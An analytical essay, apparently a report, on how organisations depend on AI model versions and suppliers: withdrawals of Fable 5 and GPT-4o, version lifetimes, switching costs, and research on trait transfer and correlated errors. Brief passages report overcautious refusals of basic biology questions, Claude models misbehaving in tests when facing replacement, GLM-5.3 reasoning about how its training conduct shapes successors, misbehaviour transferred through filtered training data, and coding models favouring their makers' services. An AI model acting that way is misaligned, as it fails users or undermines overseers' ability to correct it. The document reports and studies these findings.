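Some customers may have depended on Fable 5 without choosing to. Greenberg Traurig warned that software set to adopt a supplier's latest model automatically could have started sending requests to Fable 5. The firm advised companies to search their systems for such connections. It added that promises to customers or rules about handling data might require a separate review before the work moved to another model. An office that had spent months getting one model approved might not have been able to follow the error message's advice on a Friday night.

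Restoring access took nearly three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and to other companies' cloud platforms a little later.

Like GPT-4o, Fable 5 came back altered. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It did so in over 99% of cases, but it also stopped harmless requests more often during routine coding and passed them to Opus 4.8. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions, and that subscribers would soon have to pay extra to use it beyond a set limit. Anyone who had tested a workflow on Fable 5 in its first three days had reason to retest that workflow.

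A customer could not have avoided the US government's intervention by switching to another American supplier. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A second supplier protects an office in a dispute with the first, but gives less protection against a government that can restrict both.

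### Who could reverse the decision

| | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ended access | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic, because of a US government order |
| Time since release | 451 days | 641 days | 3 days |
| Notice to users | Almost none | 15 days | A few hours at most |
| Supplier's substitute | GPT-5, new that day | GPT-5.2, with tone controls | Claude Opus 4.8 |
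| Outcome | Back within days for subscribers | Stayed retired | Back after 19 days, with stricter blocking |

Fable 5's users had the least warning but probably the easiest substitute. Anyone who had used Claude for work the week before had used other models, and their old prompts still suited those models. GPT-4o's users had to move in August 2025 to a model that nobody outside OpenAI had much experience with. By February 2026, they had had six months to get used to GPT-4o's successors.

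Users changed the outcome only once, when GPT-4o was first withdrawn. OpenAI could restore the model on its own authority, and the people complaining included subscribers who could cancel. Hirschman called this kind of complaint voice, and here the threat of exit backed it. Fable 5's customers had no such leverage. Anthropic already agreed with them but was not free to act, and they had no subscription with the government, which could act, to cancel. The model came back because the company and the government negotiated, and there is no sign that users' complaints sped up the negotiations.

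OpenAI gave way to the users' protest in August 2025, but it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement and didn't stop it. The users' attachment had kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. OpenAI spent part of that time building what they liked about it into newer models, then cited those models as a reason for retiring it. The protest may therefore have helped OpenAI satisfy most of GPT-4o's admirers with something else, leaving the rest too few to matter commercially. Hoover's popularity, by contrast, protected him until he died, because his admirers could have hurt a president politically for firing him.

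### Does dependence grow with time in use?

People probably depend more on an adviser the longer they have had it, because switching tends to get harder with use. These two withdrawals appear to fit that pattern. GPT-4o's removal after 451 days set off months of protest, while the loss of Claude Fable 5 after three days mainly led users to worry about what might happen next.

But the cases also differ in many other ways. GPT-4o was the default in a mass-market chatbot, and people loved its manner. Fable 5 was a specialised model for long coding and office tasks, and its supplier expected to restore it. The evidence also differs. Researchers collected tens of thousands of posts about GPT-4o, whereas accounts of Fable 5's absence come mostly from company notices and the press, which may have missed some losses. For example, if a hospital had lost two weeks of work in June, it might not have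 told a reporter. With two cases and at least five differences between them, no one can say how much of the contrast is due to time.

GPT-4o's two removals make a slightly better comparison, because the model and the supplier are the same in both. The model had been available for 190 days longer at the second removal, so that removal should have been harder if dependence simply grew with time. The protest was indeed larger, but removal was much easier in terms of usage, since only one user in a thousand still chose the model each day. Casual users may have stopped using the model while devoted ones stayed. The users left in February would then have been more dependent on average than those in August, even if none of them had become more dependent in the meantime.

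The reasons in Wu's study are mixed evidence on whether attachment to a model takes time to form. Many posts cited trust or a continuing relationship, which do take time. But the style and quality of the responses came up nearly three times as often as personalised help and shared history, and a person can like a model's style on the first day. Dependence can also arise very quickly when a model does something that no other can. For example, a security team that used Mythos 5 to find a serious flaw on its second day with the model would have badly missed the model on the fourth day.

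A more basic difficulty is that 641 days is the model's age, not how long each person had used it. Some of the protesters may have used GPT-4o since its launch and others for a month, and neither Lai nor Wu recorded which. A supplier could test the idea with data it already holds by grouping everyone who loses a model on the same day by how long they had used it, then comparing how many weeks each group needs to get back to its usual amount of work. It would still have to account for usefulness, because people who find a model useful both keep it longer and miss it more.

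## What carries over from one model version to the next

An office that keeps one AI supplier for ten years will take advice from a long series of model versions, most of which the supplier will have withdrawn by the end. That is far more turnover than the FBI has had among its directors since Hoover. But the turnover matters much less if each version repeats the judgments of the one before, as a new director might if their predecessor had picked, trained and briefed them.

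### How long versions last

Suppliers publish the dates they withdraw versions, so anyone can work out how long a version lasted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 launched on 29 September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, and the company's *Model deprecations* gives its retirement date as 30 November 2026, 427 days later.

The table shows the same subtraction for seven other versions. The dates come from the same two pages, from OpenAI's shutdown list, and from Google's table for cloud customers and its notes for developers. The end date for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

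| Version | Available from | Withdrawn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 142 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 481 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 491 |
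| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 532 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 copy | 20 November 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 785 |

The median of these eight lifetimes is 454 days, so a ten-year term of about 3,652 days would cover eight such versions in a row. The eight versions are only examples. Adding the four Gemini 1.5 versions, which Google retired after exactly a year each, would lower the median to 365 days, and a ten-year term would then cover ten versions. James Comey's tenure, the shortest completed by any FBI director since Hoover, was longer than any lifetime in the table.

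These are the dates for developers, whose software sends requests to a model directly. People who use a chat app can lose a version much sooner. Anthropic removed Opus 4.1 from the menu in its app on 16 January 2026, 164 days after its release, while developers kept it until August. Most ChatGPT users first lost GPT-4o in August 2025, 451 days after its release, while developers can use a copy of it until January 2027.

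Notice periods vary as well. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, though its preview models may get only two weeks. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for the remaining copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and did not explain the difference in its list. Google recorded the end of Gemini 3.7 Flash in its notes on the day it happened, twelve weeks before the model's introductory price was due to expire on 31 December.

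When a Claude version retires, requests to it fail, which is disruptive but impossible to overlook. Google now often sends requests for an old version to a newer one automatically, so the office keeps working, but the staff may not realise that a different adviser is answering. The replacement may also cost more because it behaves differently. From 15 December 2026, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon, at the same price per unit of text. According to Releasebot's copy of the announcement, Carbon can generate more text on complex tasks, which makes each answer slower and more expensive.

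### What stays and what changes

Successive versions of a model come from the same supplier, which keeps most of its rules from one version to the next. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which set out how the companies' models should behave, cover successive versions, although the companies revise them. Training methods and data probably change gradually too, since the same people are building on their earlier work, but suppliers publish too little for outsiders to be sure.

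The customer's own material also mostly carries over. Stored memory sits outside the model, so a new version can read what an old one saved. But the supplier can change the memory system. In July 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude's daily summary of past conversations with separate entries under categories, and in August it began leaving out sensitive topics such as health unless the user opts in. An office that kept the same model version all summer could therefore have an adviser that remembered different things by September.

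Instructions are safest in the customer's own files. OpenAI scheduled its feature for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026 and told developers to move the text into their own software. Fine-tuning is harder to carry over, because a fine-tuned model shuts down on the same day as the model it came from. The customer still has its training examples but has to fine-tune a new model, and from January 2027 OpenAI will stop letting customers, including existing ones, start new fine-tuning through its self-service platform.

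Unchanged instructions still need retesting with a new model version, and some settings may no longer be available. Developers used to set a model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Anthropic's newest interface rejects that setting, and Anthropic suggests using written instructions instead. An office that had set a low temperature so that similar cases got similar answers would have to find another way to keep them consistent.

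Suppliers encourage users to carry over as much as possible. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* recommends turning on memory and letting the new model search old conversations. It also suggests asking Claude to read the conversations a user liked best and write instructions for itself based on them. This is sensible advice for someone who misses a familiar tone, but it is nearly the opposite of what a decision-maker seeking a second opinion needs, because it is like asking a new economist to imitate the last one's most popular memos.

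### What changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini

Many people who protested at GPT-4o's removal thought that its successors had less empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tried to measure whether that was true. A clinical psychologist wrote one side of 14 conversations, eight with a person seeking mental-health support and six with a person using the AI as a companion. The user's ten messages in each conversation never varied, so any difference had to come from the replies. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each went through every conversation five times. That made 14 × 3 × 5 = 210 conversations and 2,100 replies, which an AI judge scored from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Four of them were these:

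| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. If the three models were equally empathetic, gaps this large would turn up about one time in nine. The changes in recognising a crisis and avoiding unsafe advice are much harder to explain by chance, and they go in opposite directions.

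The two models differed more in some conversations than they did on average. In one with a distressed 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, while GPT-4o scored 9.68. A counsellor who had learned to check GPT-4o's replies for missed warning signs would have had to start checking its successor's for overconfident advice.

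The study is weaker as evidence that the protesters were wrong. The AI judge runs on a platform that belongs to the first author's company, and nobody has yet compared its scores with those of human clinicians. Nearly all the empathy scores are close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference to show. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. So people who found the new models colder may have noticed a difference that this judge can't detect.

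Keeman and Keeman suggest another explanation. GPT-4o's replies were more uneven than GPT-5-mini's, and users may have remembered the best ones. That is plausible, but o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's, and it never had nearly as many admirers. They reply that few people chatted with o4-mini, which may be right, but the study doesn't test it.

### Traits that can pass through training data

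A successor can have a new tone and still share its predecessor's leanings. These leanings may carry over through text written by older models, which suppliers may use to train newer ones. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that removing objectionable material from that text before training may not prevent this.

In one experiment, researchers told a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about the animal, but when the animal was an owl, it named the owl as its favourite in about 60 percent of its answers, up from 12 percent. In other experiments, a teacher trained to misbehave passed on some of its misbehaviour in the same way.

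The important condition is that the teacher and student must share a base model, meaning that they start from the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Numbers from one family of models did not reliably affect a student from another. A simplified version of the mathematics helps to explain why. Suppose training has moved the teacher a small distance Δ from the shared starting point. Its outputs then differ from the original model's by about *J*Δ, where *J* describes how outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. A student that starts at the same point and takes one small training step towards those outputs moves by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *η* is the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two movements together:

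Δ · (*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*‖*J*Δ‖²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. The student may not move towards the teacher, but it never moves away, whether the training text is about owls or just a list of numbers. If the student had started from different parameters, its *J* would be different, and nothing would guarantee that the two movements point the same way.

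Version names don't show whether two models share a base. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 passed traits to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point.

More recent work makes the effect look fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on two small open models. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original parameters alone and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called its rank. When the teacher loved wolves, the results for one of the models were as follows:

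| Training method for the student | Answers that mentioned wolves |
|---|---|
| No training on the teacher's numbers | 8.9% |
| LoRA, rank 2 | 1.0% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 50.4% |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 10.3% |

An add-on that was too small or too large thus carried over little or nothing. When Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters instead of an add-on, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the opening instruction, a standard line giving the model's name and maker. At rank 32, the share fell from 50.4 percent to 12.9 percent when that line was present in training but missing from the test.

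Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains those results too. The dependence on context also offers limited reassurance, because a supplier may well use the same standard opening line in training and in its finished product.

Subliminal learning is a reason to doubt that a new version will bring fresh judgment if it shares a base model with the old one and learned from data the old one helped write. Filtering that data for visible bias wouldn't remove the doubt. But suppliers give new versions far more than a small amount of additional training, and the experiments transferred simple preferences rather than, say, a habit of underestimating inflation. Shared staff, data and rules of behaviour are probably a larger source of continuity.

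### Mistakes that different models share

Models can make the same mistakes even if neither taught the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If two models picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree only a third of the time.

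The 60 percent figure doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. If two versions each independently missed 100 questions out of 1,000, they would both be wrong on about ten and would agree on about six of those. But some questions are harder than others, so two models tend to miss the same ones, and the overlap is usually larger than ten.

Shared mistakes matter most when an office uses the new version to check the old one's work. Someone will look into it if the two give different answers, but when both give the same wrong answer, the check only makes everyone more confident in it.

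Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same design, tended to make more of the same mistakes. This suggests that changing versions will usually bring less fresh judgment than changing suppliers. But the larger and more accurate models made strongly correlated mistakes even when different companies had built them. The models an office would most want as advisers are therefore least likely to catch each other's errors. These findings come mostly from exam-style questions, which have one right answer. They may not apply to open questions, such as whether to build a port, where two models could weigh the same facts differently.

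### Keeping retired versions

When an economist leaves a ministry, their successor can usually still phone them. The ministry normally can't consult a retired model version, though the supplier may keep a copy. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights (the parameters that make up a model) of every version it had released to the public, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists.

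Anthropic gave four reasons for treating the retirement of models as a problem. Some users value a particular version, and researchers lose the chance to study it. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. The last reason, which Anthropic called the most speculative, was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

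Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about how future models should be developed, but it didn't promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement but asked for more support for users who would miss a particular version. Anthropic then published a support page for those users.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says paying subscribers can still use the model and developers can get access on request. Opus 3 had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a blog. The company has not committed to doing the same for other versions, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. In December 2026 it still only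 hoped to make past models public again "at some point".

For most versions, a customer has a promise that the old adviser still exists but no right to consult it. Access would be useful even to an office that preferred the new version, because staff could put the same question to both and see whether the advice had changed. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange through its sales team for dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, so an office with enough money might keep its old adviser for a while.

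### Models that reason about their successors

Human advisers often try to influence who replaces them and what the replacement will think. An AI model has shown faintly similar behavior. Apollo Research (2026), a safety laboratory, reports in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its conduct in training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

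If a model could make its traits carry over to the next version, a change of version would be less of a break than it seemed, and neither the supplier nor the customer would have chosen the continuity. But a model can reason about having this influence without being able to exert it. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that training meant to make models behave well "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a company with full control of the training struggles to make a trait hold everywhere, a model that only occasionally reasons about its future will probably struggle more.

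The two findings concern different companies' models, so one doesn't simply cancel out the other. Lindsey's point also makes it riskier to rely on good traits carrying over. In an office's more unusual work, a new version may be less frank about uncertainty than the old one, even if the supplier's published rules require frankness, because the training may have taken hold only in situations like those it covered. A bad trait could also survive in just one kind of situation, where a general test would miss it.

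### When a version change is turnover

A version change counts as turnover to the extent that the new version's judgments are independent of the old version's and the decision-maker can choose when the change happens. An office can estimate both the degree of independence and the decision-maker's control over timing.

To test whether a new version's judgment is independent of the old one's, an office can save the old version's answers to a few hundred real questions before losing access to it. Once the outcomes are known, staff put the questions it got wrong to the new version, with stored memory turned off so it can't look up the old answers, and count how many mistakes it repeats. Agreement on right answers is little help, since any two good advisers would agree on those. The questions should come from the office's own unpublished cases, because a newer model's training data may include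 the outcomes of public events, which would make it look more independent than it is.

The count also needs a comparison, because some evidence would mislead anyone. Suppose the old version got 40 questions wrong. The new version repeats 28 of those mistakes, a rival supplier's model repeats 22, and an analyst who hasn't seen the earlier answers repeats 10. The new version is an improvement, but most of the old blind spots remain. Changing supplier would remove only a few more of them, and the analyst is far more independent of the old version than either model is. If the analyst had repeated 27, misleading evidence would be the more likely cause.

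To measure how much choice it has over timing, the office can count the days between the successor's release and the old version's removal. Anthropic removes Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027 and recommends replacing it with Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September 2026, so customers have 122 days to switch. Users of Gemini 3.7 Flash had 36 days after Gemini 3.8 Flash appeared, and most ChatGPT users had none when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. Even with 122 days, customers can choose when to switch but can't keep the old version, whereas a president can dismiss an FBI director on any day or leave them in place for the full ten years.

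An office with 122 days to move to a new model version has time to prepare. But if the new version repeats 28 of the old one's 40 mistakes, the office will get advice based on much the same judgment as before. If it wanted a new adviser because of those mistakes, it would have to look beyond the next version.

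## How readily businesses change AI suppliers

If a new version of a model repeats the old one's mistakes, an office can try another supplier. OpenRouter, an online marketplace, connects a customer's software to hundreds of AI models through a single interface, so a developer can switch to another company's model by changing a name in the request. If technical obstacles were the main reason businesses stayed with a supplier, we would expect OpenRouter's customers to move quickly to whichever model offers the best value.

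Most businesses did not change AI suppliers in 2025. A closed model, such as Claude or GPT-5, is available only from its maker and the maker's partners. The maker of an open model publishes its parameters, so any company with enough computing power can run it and sell access. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites data from May to September 2025 in which closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic. They cost around six times as much as open models, which reached about 90% of their performance.

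### Why customers paid more

Taboga took these figures from MIT Sloan's summary of *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Nagle and Yue collected daily counts of the tokens (the word fragments by which suppliers bill) that each model processed, and the price each seller charged. They then matched the models to their scores on standard tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Open models processed 20.7% of the tokens but earned 4.2% of the revenue.

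Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that an open model beat on both price and test scores, because an average price gap might only mean that closed models are better at the work people need. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B, for example, outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 0.75 to 0.67 on GPQA and by 0.52 to 0.46 on a coding test. It cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more. If everyone using these closed models had switched to a better and cheaper open one, average prices would have fallen by about 70%. Nagle and Yue scale this up to savings of $24.8 billion for the whole market in 2025, but OpenRouter handles only about 1% of that market, so the total is a rough guess.

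Nagle and Yue don't attribute that sum to lock-in, because they can't separate the possible reasons customers stayed. Some customers had probably adapted their prompts to one model, which made switching harder. Others may have valued reliability that the tests don't measure, wanted an established company to hold responsible, distrusted Chinese models or never noticed the alternative. Customers could also have saved some of the money by switching to newer, cheaper closed models. Avoiding open models wouldn't explain why they passed those up, so habit or old prompts probably explain part of the pattern.

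OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service whose main attraction is the freedom to switch suppliers. Nagle and Yue argue that other businesses are therefore even less likely to switch. That seems right where businesses stay out of habit or inattention. But many companies with strict security requirements buy directly from a supplier, and they may have better reasons to stay than a developer on OpenRouter does.

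### What changed by the summer of 2026

Taboga also gives newer OpenRouter figures for the closed models of the four leading American suppliers, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four suppliers (trillions) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

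The investor Tunguz found a similar pattern in June 2026, when open models produced 69.1% of the tokens in a count of open and closed models. The 80% figure is therefore badly out of date, though the counts cover slightly different sets of models.

Taboga reads the fall as a sign that customers' loyalty is not permanent. That may be right, but use of the four suppliers' closed models nearly tripled in the same six months, while use of everything else grew about fifteenfold. Customers could have kept their existing work with a supplier and sent new work elsewhere, so its share would have fallen sharply even if no customer left. The closed models' share of spending may also be much larger than their share of tokens. If they still cost six times as much as the rest, 23% of the tokens would account for nearly two-thirds of the spending.

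Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked OpenRouter use for 20 days before and after several model launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. The customers who switched did so within days and stayed with Anthropic. Some customers didn't upgrade, since Claude 3.7 stayed in heavy use after Claude 4 came out. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, also found in request logs from late 2025 that older versions were still used after newer releases.

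*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) cites a survey of larger businesses in which 11% of teams had changed AI supplier in the past year and 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already used. The survey came from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic and so has some interest in showing that customers stay.

### Using several suppliers at once

Few large companies rely on a single AI supplier. In a January 2026 survey of 100 executives at very large companies, also cited by Costa, 81% said their company was using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68% in mid-2025. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm behind the survey, owns part of OpenAI. JPMorgan built a portal for more than 200,000 employees and made it work with different outside models because it did not want "to be beholden to any one model provider".

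Costa thinks companies buy from several suppliers because the models are good at different things. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, started with OpenAI alone and added Anthropic and Google in 2025 after running its own tests on legal work. Google's Gemini was strongest at drafting and OpenAI's o3 at pre-trial analysis. If a company uses each supplier for a different job, it has no backup already in place. But Harvey's tests would help it in a dispute with a supplier, because it already knows which model is second best at drafting and roughly how much worse the drafts would be.

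Actual usage is more concentrated than the surveys suggest. Demirer and colleagues examined company accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found that the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those companies still gave one model over 90% of their work, and the researchers conclude that they were mostly experimenting. Azure sold mainly OpenAI's closed models at the time, so a company could count as using several models when all of them came from OpenAI. A company that used one model on Azure and bought Claude elsewhere might have counted as using only one.

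A second supplier also requires its own security review, data agreement and billing system. Employees sometimes add suppliers without telling anyone, and one company in Costa's paper discovered $120,000 a year of AI spending on staff payment cards. Until then, it would have had trouble planning a move away from those suppliers.

Individuals can use several AI suppliers more easily than businesses can. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 active users of chat assistants and found that 82.4% used at least two, which it interprets as a sign of low switching costs. But the respondents were unusually keen on technology, and people can start using a second chat app without moving anything out of the first.

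### What a move costs

Some businesses do leave a supplier completely. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to Taboga. Taboga doesn't say how long the move took or what it cost, but Lindy presumably expected it to cost less than it would save.

The savings from a cheaper model grow with the number of requests, but rewriting and testing a prompt takes about the same effort whether it runs ten times a day or ten million. A heavy user can therefore recover the cost of switching quickly, while a light user, such as a small hospital, may never recover it if its prompts are just as complicated.

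One small part of the cost of switching is easier to measure. When software sends the same long history with every request, a supplier can store a processed copy, called a cache, and charge much less to reuse it. A new supplier has no such copy. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the price of continuing with a DeepSeek model that already had the history cached to the price of sending the same history to a Qwen model for the first time.

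| Length of history | Extra charge for the first request after moving |
|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1,225% |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,412% |
| 200,000 tokens | 2,529% |

For the longest history, the first request to the new supplier, Qwen, cost about 26 times as much as staying with DeepSeek, which had the history cached. Qwen's charge was still 44% lower than DeepSeek's would have been without a cache, so the customer was giving up a discount rather than paying a penalty for leaving. It would pay the extra charge only once for each history, because the new supplier then stores its own copy. That is a minor obstacle to a permanent move, but the charges could add up for software that switches between suppliers all day in search of the lowest price.

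### Is lock-in weak, or is it moving?

One reason to think lock-in is weak is that businesses connect to different models in much the same way, which made installing a new one the quick part of the Pentagon's move. Suppliers also overtake one another quickly. Nagle and Yue found that open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's GPQA score in early 2024, but 13 weeks in early 2025. A supplier that raised its prices or let its quality slip would soon face a better rival.

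Companies may also have reason to stay when suppliers overtake each other quickly, because a rival's lead may not last long enough to repay the cost of switching. Suppose a rival's model would be worth $1 million a year more to a company, but the company's current supplier will probably catch up in three months. The company would gain only about $250,000 by switching, so it should stay if switching costs $400,000. This may be one reason so many teams wait for their own supplier's next version.

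AI might weaken lock-in more directly by writing software. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) considers what happens when coding agents let a business build programs it used to rent. The business owns the code and can take it elsewhere. It now depends on an AI supplier to help write the code, but Klotz expects this dependence to be looser, because several suppliers offer comparable models and none of them owns the finished program.

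Klotz expects businesses to build only some of their own software. By a common estimate, running and maintaining software accounts for 60 to 80% of its lifetime cost, and AI reduces that part less than it reduces the cost of writing the first version. Regulated businesses will mostly keep buying software that a vendor has already certified. Vendors are also adding AI assistants that learn a customer's habits, which makes their products harder to leave. A company that builds software with a supplier's AI models exposes its source code and business rules to that supplier. It can avoid this by running an open model on its own machines, usually with some loss of quality. Klotz reasons from economic theory and earlier research and doesn't measure what companies have done.

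Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, is more worried about the tools that produce the code. A business has what she calls "software production lock-in" when it has fitted its agents, stored knowledge, tests and staff skills to one supplier's models. It could own every line of its payroll program and still struggle to change the program's tax rules without that supplier. This too is an argument about what could happen, and she doesn't estimate how common such lock-in is.

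The two arguments are compatible, because Klotz mostly describes who controls a finished program, while Schieferdecker mostly describes who can produce the next version. They would disagree about a particular company only if they disagreed about how much of the material surrounding its current model another model could use. Taboga lists some of that material, including conversation histories, agent permissions, connections to other software and tests tuned to one model's behaviour.

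The tests a company uses to choose a replacement model can favor the model it already has. Suppose it scores summaries by how closely they match 500 approved examples, all written by its present model. A rival whose summaries were equally accurate but ordered differently would score badly, and the company would conclude that no other model was good enough. Using examples written by staff, or a list of facts that each summary must contain, would give the rival a fairer chance.

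AI can also help with much of the work of switching suppliers, such as rewriting prompts and converting stored notes. It can't supply an explanation that nobody wrote down, and people still have to check the result. I think lock-in to a particular model is now fairly weak for businesses that send short, separate requests. The OpenRouter data are nearly useless for judging lock-in among businesses that have built agents and memory around a model, because they measure token use and not what the customer has built.

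### Do coding models favour their makers?

A model that writes software also helps determine what the software depends on. Programs often rely on outside services to store files or translate text, and companies such as Google and Amazon sell both those services and AI models. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models select their own makers' services more often than other models select those same services.

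They used ten models with ties to a company that sells such services:

- Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro
- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, which they tied to both OpenAI's and Microsoft's services because of the companies' partnership
- Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova-2 Lite
- IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small and Granite 4.0 H Tiny
- Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Qwen3 Coder Flash

Three more models, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast, served as controls because their makers had no known ties to the services in the test.

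The researchers wrote 20 programming scenarios, such as converting speech to text or passing messages between programs, and checked that several companies sold a suitable service for each. Every scenario had four tasks, and each task had three versions: a plain description, code with a gap to fill, and one with a list of the available services. Each of the 13 models answered every version five times, producing 15,600 pieces of code in total.

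Simply counting how often Nova Pro chose Amazon would be misleading, because Amazon's services are popular and any model might choose them. The measure was therefore a difference:

bias = share of the model's code using its maker's services − share of the controls' code using those same services

If, say, Nova Pro chose Amazon 60% of the time and the controls chose it 48% of the time, Nova Pro's bias would be 12 percentage points. The researchers calculated this difference within each scenario, then averaged across scenarios. Code that used two companies' services counted as half for each.

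Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant bias towards their makers. At Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, only the cheaper of each company's two models showed it. Listing the alternatives in the request didn't reliably reduce the bias.

Ten of the models, seven of them with ties to a service company, then worked as agents, planning and building complete ten-file projects in 2,000 runs. Four files in each project repeated the earlier tasks, so the researchers could compare the results directly.

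| Model | Bias on single pieces of code | Bias when building a project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Nova Pro | +12.2 points | +30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Below zero | +16.3 points |

All seven models favoured their makers when they worked as agents, and the bias grew significantly for six of them. To test whether this happened only because of having information about all ten files in advance, the researchers had three models write the same projects in one go, without an agent's tools. Nova Pro then chose Amazon 23.3% of the time, compared with 70.0% as an agent. The difference was much smaller for GPT-5.4 Mini (37.9% compared with 43.5%), so working as an agent doesn't affect every model equally.

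### Whether early choices persist

Each project also contained four later files whose tasks had little to do with the first. For instance, a project that began with messaging might later need translation, and the choice of messaging service did not limit the choice of translator. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file 75.6% of the time, and when it did, Google's services made up 90.3% of its choices in the later files. Qwen 3.6 Plus chose Alibaba for the first file only 4.5% of the time, but when it did, it chose Alibaba for 77.8% of the later choices.

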